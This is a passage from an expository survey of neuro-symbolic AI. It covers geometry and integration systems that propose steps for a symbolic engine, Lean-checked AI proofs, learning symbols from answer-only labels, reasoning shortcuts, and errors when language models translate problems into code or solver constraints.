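*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, which has no neural network. HAGeo adds points with promising properties, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle, and makes up to 4,096 attempts at each problem on ordinary processors. Its engine solved 15 problems alone, and adding random points let it solve ten more, about as many as AlphaGeometry's language model added to its own engine.

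The language model's proposals may still have been better than random ones, because HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can test more points in the same time. On a larger set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%, random points 49.9% and HAGeo's rules 64.3%, but AlphaGeometry again ran with its slower engine. A fair test would give the language model's proposals to the faster engine, which Duan and colleagues did not do. *Newclid* (2024) presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry and concentrates on a new symbolic solver because it considers the original one so important to AlphaGeometry's results. AlphaGeometry2 also has a new engine, over 300 times faster than the first, so its gains do not come only from better language models.

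The faulty proof in the table shows that the guarantee holds only if the engine's deductions are valid. Duan and colleagues found that step 9 of AlphaGeometry's published proof for a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. The language model only adds points, so the engine must have accepted an invalid deduction. To guard against similar mistakes in HAGeo, Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check its proofs of the olympiad problems by hand.

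AlphaGeometry also lacks the syllogistic prover's completeness. It has no fallback search that is certain to find a missing construction, so poor proposals can prevent a proof as well as delay it. The engine's rules further limit what the system can prove. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve call for advanced techniques such as inversion, which its engine doesn't include. Chervonyi and colleagues think these problems can be solved without such techniques, but the solutions would be longer and need more constructions.

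### AlphaIntegrator

In AlphaGeometry, the engine makes all the deductions between one construction and the next. Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, gave the network a choice at every step. Their system finds indefinite integrals, which means finding a function whose derivative is a given expression. At each step, a small language model names part of the current expression, a rule to apply to it, and any details the rule needs. For

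∫ *x*(4*x* + log *x* − 2) d*x*,

it might choose the substitution *y* = log *x*. A symbolic engine then does the algebra and returns

∫ (*y* + 4*e*ʸ − 2)*e*²ʸ d*y*.

At each step, the model proposes up to five actions for the current expression. The engine discards any that are invalid, and the search tries the most probable of the rest first. This repeats with each new expression until no integral sign is left.

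A network that proposes steps for solving an integral resembles the networks that choose from a fixed set of operations, but here a poor choice doesn't make the answer wrong. If a network chooses addition for a problem that needs subtraction, the calculator returns a wrong answer. An unhelpful substitution makes the integral harder to solve, but the new integral is still equivalent to the old one because the system allows only steps that preserve the answer.

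The model has ten million weights. Ünsal and colleagues trained it on 42.5 million steps, most of them from solutions by SymPy, an open-source algebra program that tries a list of methods in turn. On 10,000 new expressions, the trained system solved 87.3% with a limit of ten seconds each, while SymPy solved 83.3% with a limit of two minutes. The trained system examined an average of 12.9 expressions for each integral it solved, versus 25.6 for SymPy. In one case, it found the substitution *u* = sin(2*x*), which SymPy had missed. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, solved 65.5% without a symbolic engine. It usually chose suitable methods but made sign and arithmetic errors in carrying them out.

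Ünsal and colleagues also compared AlphaIntegrator with an earlier network that writes the answer directly. For integrals of the form *k*₁ cos(*k*₂*x*), with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 50, the earlier network failed on 20.7% even with ten guesses, while AlphaIntegrator solved them all. The answer is (*k*₁/*k*₂) sin(*k*₂*x*), so the earlier network had to divide the coefficients itself, whereas AlphaIntegrator's model only had to recognise the pattern and leave the division to the engine. For tan(*k*₂*x*), AlphaIntegrator failed on 14.1% and the earlier network on 17.4%.

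### Proofs found first and checked afterwards

An integral is usually much easier to check than to find, because differentiating the answer should give back the original expression. A network could write the whole answer and leave only this check to a symbolic program. Several major AI proofs of 2026 followed the same pattern on a far larger scale, using Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof is code that breaks an argument into elementary steps, each of which a program checks mechanically.

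OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes how an internal model found ten new results, people used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, from September 2026, announced a proof that, according to the standard equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel, reached the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. A different model then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

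OpenAI's October results followed the same order. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. AI systems can also formalise long human proofs, and have become faster at it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and the company reported in November that the same work now took 30 hours.

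Some results have appeared without a formal check. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points a fixed distance apart, and OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's 6 October release of results on 372 open problems. Only 42% had complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean versions as they became available.

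### Whether the checker must take part in the search

These proofs show that a network can find a difficult argument in ordinary mathematical language, with the formal check left to the end. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code, so symbolic programs may have helped them. But a wrong argument could not have passed the final check however the agents had found it, so checking only the finished proof is enough to prevent accepted errors.

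Checking each step as the network proposes it, rather than only the finished proof, saves a lot of work when the network is unreliable but very little when it is highly reliable. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the network gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the checker sees only complete proofs and the network starts again after every failure, the network must write about 50/*p*⁵⁰ steps on average before a proof passes. If the checker tests each step immediately and the network retries only the steps that fail, the average is about 50/*p*. For *p* = 0.9, this is roughly 9,700 steps when only complete proofs are checked and 56 when each step is. For *p* = 0.999, the figures are 53 and 50.

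In real searches, a checker also accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, so success still depends on choosing which steps to try. A network can also repair a failed proof instead of starting again. The symbolic engine may do part of the search itself. AlphaGeometry's engine makes every available deduction in seconds, and an engine that fast can be worth including in the search even when the network is strong.

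Even when Lean is used only to check a finished argument, the argument must first be written in Lean, which can take a search of its own. A model can run its Lean code, read the errors and try again, so the checker's errors can help at this stage even if the checker wasn't used to find the argument. The formal proof may also differ from the original. In September, Quanta Magazine reported on an argument by the mathematician Levent Alpöge for which a formal proof of one version of the statement already existed. A mathematician quoted in the article said the formal proof gave the community confidence in the statement, but that work to understand Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had only just begun.

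### What a checker needs

Propose-and-check designs work only where a checker exists. Most questions people ask language models, such as how to word a difficult letter, have no formal rules that define a correct answer. Even in mathematics, a checker can check only what its language can express. The first AlphaGeometry's language covered 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2 raised this to 88%. The remaining 12% involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. Lean is far more general, but someone has to define the relevant concepts in it before it can check a proof about them.

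The formal statement must also match what its author meant, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Comparing the statements is still much less work than checking the proofs. For the ten results from August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with their intended meaning instead of reading 249 pages. In the October release, the formal statement of a major result on the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

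A Lean proof also establishes only the statement it proves. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers still have to check the written argument for that result.

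## Learning the symbols when only final answers are labelled

Calculators, solvers and proof checkers work on symbols. When the input is an image, a network has to learn which symbol each image stands for, and the training data often give only the final answer. Two photographed digits might be labelled only with their sum, 5, which could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. If the reader network picks one digit for each image and ordinary code adds them, a wrong total doesn't show which digit was wrong or what it should have been. The gradient through these discrete choices is zero, so it doesn't help either.

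The simplest remedy is to label the symbols too. A small network trained on labelled handwritten digits reads about 99% of new ones correctly, and the calculator needs no training. But each pair of seven-digit numbers then needs fourteen labels, one for each digit, instead of a single label for the answer. For some concepts, nobody can list the cases in advance. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) give the example of a "danger" detector for a self-driving car in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*.

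### Adding up every combination that gives the answer

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, trained a digit reader from sums alone. Their system extends a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. For addition, the programmer writes one rule:

```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.
```

This means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The network supplies only the probabilities for `digit`. If the label is 5, six combinations fit:

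P(sum = 5) = p₁(0)p₂(5) + p₁(1)p₂(4) + p₁(2)p₂(3) + p₁(3)p₂(2) + p₁(4)p₂(1) + p₁(5)p₂(0),

where p₁ and p₂ are the reader's probabilities for the two images. Training minimises −log P(sum = 5). Andor and colleagues' loss for reading comprehension adds up probabilities in the same way, but over calculations instead of digits.

Suppose the reader gives the first image probabilities of 0.5 for 2, 0.3 for 1 and 0.2 for 7, and gives the second 0.6 for 3, 0.1 for 4 and 0.3 for 8. Only the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4) add up to the labelled sum of 5, so P(sum = 5) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. The first pair supplies 91% of this total and the second 9%. These shares act as graded labels for the individual digits. For the first image, the gradient pushes the probability of 2 up towards 0.91, the probability of 1 down towards 0.09, and the probability of 7 towards zero.

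An untrained reader has no such preferences, but some totals are unambiguous. A total of 0 can only come from two 0s, and 18 only from two 9s. A total of 1 needs a 0 and a 1, so a reader that already recognises 0 can learn 1 from these examples, and so on through the other digits.

DeepProbLog can train the network even when the addition code is not differentiable. It finds the combinations that satisfy the rule, writes them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit computes each value together with its derivative. Adding two values adds their derivatives, and multiplying *a* by *b* gives the derivative *a*′*b* + *ab*′. The circuit's output therefore includes the gradient for each of the reader's probabilities, which ordinary backpropagation then uses to train the network.

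On sums of two single digits, DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than a conventional network with 19 outputs, one for each total. A second conventional network, which processed the two images separately with shared weights, came closer but still learned more slowly and was less accurate. Manhaeve and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on three-digit numbers after training it on single digits, with only a small change to the program and no further training. Accuracy fell somewhat because the system had six digits to read instead of two.

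### The cost of the sum

Two *N*-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ possible readings, which is 100 for single-digit numbers, 100 million for four-digit numbers and 10¹⁶ for eight-digit numbers. Checking a reading takes only one addition, but as *N* grows there are too many readings to list.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing every possible reading by testing incomplete ones. If the target is 63 and the candidate last digits are 7 and 5, the sum must end in 2, so the system can discard every reading with those last digits at once. It can also stop early, because it tracks the combined probability of the readings known to give the target and of those known not to. The first is a lower bound on the target's probability, and one minus the second is an upper bound.

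The table shows the percentage of correct sums and the reasoning time per training example for several methods trained only on sums. *A-NeSI* (2022) trains additional networks to approximate the calculation.

| Method | Two digits each | Four digits each | Eight digits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | Timed out |
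| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| A-NeSI, one variant | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

Stopping early barely reduced accuracy on four-digit numbers and made the calculation 23 times faster. On eight-digit numbers, accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. A-NeSI's time barely grew. Its low score on four-digit numbers partly reflects the short training that Valentin and colleagues gave every method, and they note that it has reached 92.6% on that task with more training. All methods trained for longer on eight digits, which is why A-NeSI scores higher there than on four. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) samples combinations that explain the answer instead of summing over all of them, and learned up to ten times faster than A-NeSI.

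The growth comes from the method and can be avoided for addition, because only the carry passes from one column to the next. A program can work through the columns and keep just two probabilities, one for each possible carry (0 or 1). Each column then involves at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so two 50-digit numbers need at most 10,000, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ complete readings. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) presents an exact method specialised for integer arithmetic, which was the only one of the methods compared that could train on 50-digit sums without timing out.

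Few problems have such a convenient structure. In one Sudoku task, the system must decide whether a photographed 9 × 9 grid is valid, and there are 10⁸¹ ways to read the 81 cells. Valentin and colleagues' exact method timed out on this task. Their version that stops early classified 75.7% of grids correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and it started from a digit reader they had already trained.

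### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning, which also trains language models to call tools, replaces the sum with sampled choices and rewards for correct answers.

Crawford, Rabusseau and Pineau (2018), in *Sequential Coordination of Deep Models for Learning Visual Arithmetic*, used reinforcement learning to train a controller. The input was a 2 × 2 grid with two or three handwritten digits and, in the hardest task, a letter that determined whether to add, multiply, or find the largest or smallest digit. The controller could move a small window over the grid, run a digit reader or a letter reader on what the window showed, and apply an arithmetic operation to a stored number. It had 30 steps, and lost 1/30 of a point for each step with the wrong number in storage and a full point if the number was wrong at the end.

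The controller learned these tasks from far fewer labelled grids than conventional networks needed. It took many thousands of attempts, but it could make them on the same few grids because running the readers and the arithmetic requires no new labels. However, Crawford and colleagues had already trained both readers to recognise characters using labelled examples, so the rewards only taught the controller which module to run and when.

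Rewards can train the reader itself if random guesses succeed often enough. For two single digits, a pair of random guesses gives the right total 6.7% of the time. For two four-digit numbers, this falls to about once in 15,000 attempts, so nearly all attempts get the same reward and the reader learns nothing from them.

Valentin and colleagues' results on a smaller problem fit this explanation. Their task was to identify 11 plant species from photographs of leaves. A fixed decision tree determined the species from three features, which had only 120 possible combinations. The network had to learn to recognize these features without feature labels. Basic reinforcement learning reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for the exact sum, and took about seven minutes instead of ten. A more elaborate method that also relied on sampling stayed at 10%, about chance, so sampling can fail even on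 a small problem.

### A solver that passes gradients

SATNet, published in 2019, puts the solver inside the network and also learns the rules. It solves an approximate version of MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. It replaces the true-or-false values with continuous ones so that gradients can reach both the conditions and the network that reads the input.

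For Sudoku, SATNet uses 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. It learned from 9,000 puzzles without being given the rules. It solved 98.3% of new puzzles when the given digits were supplied as symbols, and 63.2% when they were supplied as handwritten images. The 63.2% seemed close to the best possible, because puzzles had 36.2 given digits on average, and a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy would read that many correctly in about 75% of puzzles.

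Chang and colleagues found that this success depended on digit labels that had leaked into training. The training error was calculated by comparing all 81 cells with the solution, including those already filled in. This is harmless when the input is symbolic, because SATNet copies the given digits and they add no error. With images, those cells contain the reader's predictions, so comparing them with the solution amounts to labelling each image. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the error, SATNet solved 0% of the puzzles, even those it had trained on, and the reader never did better than chance.

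In their tests, eight of ten runs failed even with the leaked labels. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, attribute this instability to a programming error and to the way the software returned the reader's predictions. Their corrected version solved 66.5% of puzzles with the leaked labels but none without them.

SATNet's failure shows that being able to pass gradients through the symbolic step is not enough to learn the symbols from final answers. DeepProbLog is given the correct addition rule, so a label on the sum immediately favours some digits over others. SATNet has to learn the digits and the rules together, and until it has partly learned one, the error gives little guidance about the other.

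Topan and colleagues solved this problem by first sorting the images into nine groups by appearance, without any labels. The system then used the numbers in the solved cells to learn which group went with which number, while also learning the rules of Sudoku. The rules alone couldn't determine this matching, because exchanging every 3 and 7 in a valid grid leaves it valid. The trained system solved 64.8% of puzzles, almost as many as with the leak. But the initial sorting had to be at least about 88% accurate, and four out of ten attempts fell short. Handwritten digits are also unusually easy to sort by shape.

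### Wrong symbols that give right answers

SATNet's reader learned nothing without labels, and the score of 0% made that obvious. A reader can also learn the wrong symbols and still produce the right answers, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose that A, B and C are three unfamiliar written signs, each standing for a digit from 0 to 9. The training data contain many images of A with B, always labelled 5, and of B with C, always labelled 7. Six assignments fit:

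| A | B | C | A + B | B + C | A + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

A reader that has learned any of these rows makes no errors in training or on new images of the same pairs, so neither an ordinary test set nor more data of the same kind can expose the problem. The rows give different answers only when someone asks for A + C. If the training data also include B + B labelled 6, B must be 3 and only the third row remains.

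Ideally, a reader with this little information would spread its probability over all six rows. DeepProbLog's loss discourages this because it treats the two images as independent. If the reader gives A equal chances of being 0 or 1, and B equal chances of being 5 or 4, half the probability falls on the wrong totals 4 and 6. The reader can give the label 5 a probability of 1 only by committing to one row, so training makes it confident in a choice for which it has no evidence.

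*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A reader that classifies pedestrians as red lights always gives the correct decision. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

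Their formal definition uses the average log-probability of the correct answers in the training data *D*:

L(θ) = (1/|*D*|) Σ log p_θ(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is an input, *y* is its labelled answer and θ stands for the network's weights. A reasoning shortcut is a reader whose L(θ) is as high as any weights can make it, but whose probabilities for the symbols differ from the true ones. This excludes ordinary errors, which further training could reduce.

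The definition also leads to a way of counting shortcuts. Let *g* be the true symbols in an input, α(*g*) the symbols that the reader reports, and β the rule that computes the answer. A reader fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

The correct reader always satisfies this condition, and every other α that satisfies it is a shortcut. The count covers readers that always give the same symbols for the same *g*, under the assumption that the image determines the symbols and the symbols determine the answer. In the example, six of the 1,000 ways to assign digits to A, B and C satisfy the condition, so five are shortcuts.

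### When only one reading fits

The symbols have a unique solution when exactly one α passes this test. Whether that happens depends on the rule, which combinations appear in training, and how the network processes its input.

For sums of two signs, which signs are added together matters most. In the example, raising A and C by 1 and lowering B by 1 leaves both totals unchanged. A third total, for either B + B or A + C, would rule this out because the same shift would change it. A total of 0 or 18 also fixes the signs in it, since both must be 0 or both must be 9. Standard digit addition includes every pair of digits, so it has only one solution, and DeepProbLog's reader could learn the correct digits from it.

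*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the clearest example of how the network's design affects which solutions are possible. The input is three bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Each answer can come from four combinations of bits. A network that reads all three bits together can map each combination to any of the four with the same answer. This allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions that always give the right answer, but only one of them reads the bits correctly. If three separate networks read one bit each, four solutions remain, because any two of the networks can swap 0 and 1 without changing the answer. If the same network reads every bit, only the correct solution remains.

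Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, looked for a general test of whether a solution is unique. They assume that each sign has a different meaning and that there are as many signs as symbols. A unique solution then requires that exchanging two symbols never turns one valid assignment into another, but this condition is not sufficient. Suppose three signs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each sign is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Exchanging two symbols in a valid assignment always breaks the rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy it. The puzzle with A, B and C also permits no exchanges and still has six solutions.

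Takemura and colleagues give the rules to a solver, exclude the intended assignment and search for any other that fits, which would be a shortcut. If the solver proves there is none, the rules determine the symbols. Deciding whether they do is coNP-complete, so a shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can rule out shortcuts quickly in every case.

The assumption that each sign has a different meaning also matters in practice. One standard test uses the digits 0 to 4 with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums have only one solution under the assumption. Without it, the images of 2, 3 and 4 could also be read as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and every sum would still be correct. An ordinary digit reader can make these errors because it is free to give two kinds of image the same label.

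### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Training on a second task with the same symbols removes the shortcuts that fail on it. Also labelling the product of A and B as 6 leaves two of the six rows, (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 5). Labelling the product of B and C as 12 then leaves only (2, 3, 4). This works if somebody can find a second task that separates the remaining solutions.

Another remedy, which needs no additional labels, is to train a further network to reconstruct the input from the symbols. This forces the reader to give different symbols to different signs. In the three-bit task, it cuts the 65,536 solutions to 4! × 4! = 576. In the example with A, B and C, it removes no solutions, because every row already has three different digits.

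Labelling some of the symbols is more reliable, and a few labels can be enough. One labelled image of A, B or C would remove the ambiguity in the example. Takemura and colleagues show that with *k* shortcuts and *r* possible symbols, finding the correct assignment takes at least log(*k* + 1)/log *r* labels, rounded up. In the worst case, it takes a label for every sign on which the solutions differ. Their repair procedure sets the meaning of one sign, runs the solver again and repeats until no shortcut is left. It needs explicit rules and a known correct assignment, and it does not check whether training will find the remaining solution.

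Even a unique assignment of labels to signs helps only if the network treats all images of a sign alike. A conventional network could learn the one labelled image of A and go on misreading the others. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, address this with prototypes. Their network turns each image into a vector *z*, and the prototype *v*ₖ for symbol *k* is the average vector of its labelled images. The probability of a symbol depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

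p(*k*) = exp(−‖*z* − *v*ₖ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*z* − *v*ⱼ‖²), with the sum taken over all symbols *j*.

The label on the final answer still trains the network, but from the start the network is now likely to classify an image as A if it resembles the labelled A.

They tested this on digit sums where both digits were even or both were odd, and on Kand-Logic, which uses coloured shapes arranged in logical patterns. They measured the reader's symbol identification with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100%. With one labelled example of each symbol, the score on the digits rose from 4% for standard DeepProbLog to 96%, and the score on Kand-Logic rose from 25% to 94%. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the 4% suggests that the standard reader had learned a consistent but wrong assignment.

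*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a pre-computed table. Before training, a solver or other program fills the table with combinations of symbols that obey the rules. For each training example, the system selects the combinations that give the labelled answer, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the reader towards the weighted result. No gradient passes through the rules, so the same loss works for every task.

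With one labelled image per symbol, this system read 96% of digits correctly in the even-and-odd task and 99% in a small visual Sudoku. An earlier method that also searched among valid combinations but had no prototypes read 27% and 32%. The low Sudoku figure is unsurprising because the labels showed only whether a 4 × 4 grid was valid, and all 24 ways of renaming the four digits fit such labels equally well. Most of the improvement probably came from the labelled images, since Andolfi and Giunchiglia's approach did about as well on the same tasks. The table's advantages were that it needed no special loss for each task and cut the training time per pass through the data by up to half.

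Both methods assume that images of the same symbol cluster closely around its prototype. Images of digits and simple shapes usually do, but pedestrians can look very different from one photograph to the next, so a single example may represent them poorly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia nevertheless also report improvements on real driving scenes. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review the available remedies and conclude that finding effective ones that don't require substantial labelling is still an open problem.

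### Correct symbols and new combinations

A reader that has learned the right symbols may still belong to a system that fails on new problems. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, trained two networks on computer-generated images of logic puzzles. Both read about 95% of the training digits correctly. One learned to produce the finished puzzle in a single step. The other repeatedly adjusted its probabilities for each cell to satisfy the rules better, and training corrected it after every adjustment. The researchers then tested both on three kinds of unfamiliar puzzle:

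| Test | Single step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

The reported overall results are 11.3% for the single-step network and 51.2% for the other. Reading the symbols correctly was not enough, so the second network also had to learn to reason in steps. It still failed on almost two-thirds of the hard puzzles.

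Shahid and Rothe also trained a version of the second network that received the correct symbols directly. It solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average, even though having the correct symbols should have made the task easier. They suggest that learning from uncertain readings makes the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Neither network used an exact solver, so these results apply to systems that learn to reason, not to networks that read symbols and pass them to fixed code. A conventional Sudoku program solves hard puzzles as reliably as easy ones, and DeepProbLog's addition rule worked on three-digit numbers without further training. Fixed code can also follow new arithmetic rules once someone writes them.

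Neither network could name the unfamiliar digits 5 to 9, and an exact solver given the wrong names would fail. The second network still solved 31 of the 50 puzzles because its rules worked on vectors instead of names. The vectors for 7 and 8 were far enough apart to show that two cells held different digits, which is most of what Sudoku requires. This information is lost if a reader passes only its best guess to a solver.

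## Errors in what is passed to and from the symbolic side

Even with an exact calculator, the network can pass on the wrong numbers or misreport the result. Mohsenvand turns this into a theorem about systems that make several calls to exact procedures, with inputs taken from the problem or from earlier results. In the word problem about video games, for example, the calls are 29 − 8 = 21 and 21 × 73.57 = 1,544.97. If each procedure computes its own function exactly, a wrong final answer requires at least one of these errors:

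- a wrong operation, such as 29 + 8
- a wrong transcription, such as copying 73.57 as 75.37
- a wrong combination of correct results, such as giving 21 as the final answer

The proof goes call by call. If the first call applies the right operation to the right numbers, its result is right. The next call can then start from a correct result, and so on until only the combination can go wrong. The theorem also limits the probability of a wrong answer:

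P(wrong answer) ≤ P(some operation is wrong) + P(some transcription is wrong) + P(the combination is wrong).

Only the original mistake counts as an error. If the mistake was to compute 29 + 8 = 37, using 37 in the later product 37 × 73.57 is not a second error. The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it can overstate the risk because some errors do no harm, as when a reader swaps the digits in 3 + 4 and still gets 7.

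### How small reading errors add up

Suppose a digit reader is 99% accurate on each digit and the system must add two three-digit numbers. If errors are independent, the reader gets all six digits right with probability 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. To get 99% of sums right, the reader needs a per-digit accuracy of 0.99^(1/6), or about 99.83%, which is about one error in 600 digits instead of one in 100. For two ten-digit numbers, it would need about 99.95%.

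Real errors are rarely independent, because one person's handwriting may be hard to read throughout. The system would read 99% of the six-digit problems correctly if all the errors fell in the same few problems, and 94% if no problem had more than one error. Independent errors give a result close to the lower figure, so assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case.

Mohsenvand measured translation errors in a small language model that he trained to call arithmetic procedures he had verified as exact. The model wrote the correct computation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. When it wrote the wrong computation, as it did for about 7% of word problems, exact arithmetic could not correct the error.

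Training the model to make the calls also lowered its accuracy on 1,069 new grade-school problems, from 54.9% to 49.1%. The trained model did worse than the original both on the 619 problems where it called the procedures (327 solved against 368) and on the 450 where it did not (198 against 219). Mohsenvand concludes that the training weakened the model's multi-step reasoning. Adding an exact operation can therefore lower a system's overall accuracy if learning to use it makes the model worse at the other steps.

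### Code that fails and code that states the wrong problem

When a network writes a program or a set of constraints, it has to translate the whole problem from ordinary language. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, but code that runs and encodes the wrong problem usually gives a result that looks like any other answer.

The earlier race puzzle shows what can happen. Ana is not first, and Cleo finishes immediately after Ana, so the correct order is Ben, Ana, Cleo. Each of these mistakes gives the solver a perfectly valid set of constraints:

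| Mistake in the translation | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| Leaves out "Ana is not first" | Two orders: Ben, Ana, Cleo and Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Writes "Ana is last" instead | No solution |
| Drops the "not", so that Ana is first | One order: Ana, Cleo, Ben |

The puzzle should have exactly one solution, so finding none or two is at least a warning sign, but the third mistake gives no warning.

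*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often generated programs run and, separately, how often those that run give the right answer. It uses AR-LSAT, a set of 230 multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. The paper reports that Logic-LM, using GPT-4, produced a runnable program for only 32.6% of the questions. Of those programs, 60.0% gave the right answer, so Logic-LM solved 19.6% of all the questions.

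Error messages help with the first kind of failure much more than with the second. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4o write one program per question and varied how many times it could repair a program that failed:

| Repairs allowed | Programs that ran | Correct among those that ran | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
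| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

The drop after the third repair is 21 questions, and some of it may be due to chance. But in every row, more than half of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. A model can also make a program run by deleting the line that caused the error, even if that line expressed a necessary condition.

The target language affects both kinds of failure. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models translate the rules of 18 tasks into logic, using five output formats. One format, DIMACS, is a bare list of numbered variables written for solvers, another uses formulas with AND, OR and NOT, and the other three are Python libraries. With two prompts per task, each format had 396 outputs.

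The errors differed by format. In DIMACS, where the model must state the number of conditions before writing them, the most common error was a wrong count (43 cases). The plain formulas mostly failed because a parser could not read them (75 cases). The Python formats avoided most of these problems, but the code often crashed (74 times with the library CPMpy, 59 with PySAT and 42 with SymPy). SymPy also timed out in 25 cases.

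DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors, in 20.5% of outputs compared with 30.3% for CPMpy, but its outputs were less accurate on average than CPMpy's. Bortolotti and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the combinations of true and false values that each formula accepts with those that the correct formula accepts, and summarised the overlap as an F1 score. CPMpy averaged 0.575 and DIMACS 0.364, counting failed outputs as zero. The best models scored far above these averages. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.991 with CPMpy and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

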